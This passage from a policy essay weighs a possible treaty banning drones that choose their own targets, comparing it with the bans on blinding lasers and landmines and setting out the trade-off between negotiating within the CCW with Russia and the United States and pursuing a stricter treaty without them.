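For short-range attacks on land, a ban on drones that choose their own targets would resemble the ban on blinding lasers. Armies would give up only the machine's choice of target and could keep terminal guidance, which steers a drone to a target a person has chosen and supplies most of the advantage. For hunting vehicles behind heavy jamming, the ban would be more like the one on anti-personnel mines, because drones that choose their own targets have no cheap substitute there, and a state that was losing a war would probably break it.

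Fear of retaliation is likely to restrain the use of autonomous drones less than it restrained the use of poison gas. If Russia sends autonomous drones against Ukrainian vehicles, Ukraine can respond in kind, but that would be hardly worse for Russian crews than the piloted drones that already attack them. Fear of retaliation might restrain attacks on cities more, if both sides' cities were vulnerable.

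### A treaty without the major powers, or weaker rules with them

The 2028 deadline will probably leave treaty supporters with an awkward choice between accepting whatever Russia and the United States will sign and taking the draft elsewhere, as the opponents of landmines did. Human Rights Watch recommended the second option in 2021.

At the preparatory meeting, Singapore argued that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with the most capable autonomous weapons didn't join, and that a premature one wouldn't be the gold standard the world needs. South Africa favours negotiations but warned against moving them out of the CCW. Singapore's objection is serious for the competition argument, because a treaty that bound Germany and Poland but not Russia would restrain the wrong side. Governments near Russia have recently withdrawn from treaties that bound them but not Russia.

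Still, a treaty banning these weapons could influence states that don't join it. Members could refuse to buy or sell the weapons, or to host them during joint operations. Makers would lose customers, and armed groups would have fewer sources. The treaty would restrict supply less than the mine ban did, because drones like the V2U run on ordinary commercial computers.

Weaker rules could include every major power but would do little to restrain them. If the rules require only that people exercise control, directly or indirectly, Russia can sign them without changing any of its drones. The voluntary exchanges that the United States proposed would be useful if states explained what their drones do when they lose contact, because rivals could check those explanations against wreckage. But a state with something to hide would continue to describe its rules vaguely.

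Countries can agree on limited restrictions with the major military powers and still adopt a stricter treaty without them. The United States, Russia, China and India all joined the 1996 restrictions on mines, and most other countries went on to ban them. The restrictions left room for that stricter treaty, although they didn't stop Russia from mining Ukraine.

A CCW protocol has the best chance with the major powers if it covers a few uses that armies can give up with little military loss and that outsiders can see. Autonomous attacks on people in towns are the obvious candidate, because they have the least military value for the harm they do and leave bodies, wreckage and witnesses. The protocol could also ban autonomous attacks on another state's crewed ships and aircraft outside an armed conflict, since China and the United States both have reason to fear a war that neither chose. In 1972,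 the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed on rules to keep their warships and aircraft from provoking one another at sea.

The treaty's supporters could agree to stricter limits among themselves. But if they want Finland and Poland to join and stay, they should probably not ban the autonomous weapon those countries would miss most in a war with Russia, a drone that hunts armoured vehicles in jammed areas that civilians have left. Banning it would make the treaty stricter on paper but give the governments most exposed to Russia a reason not to sign.
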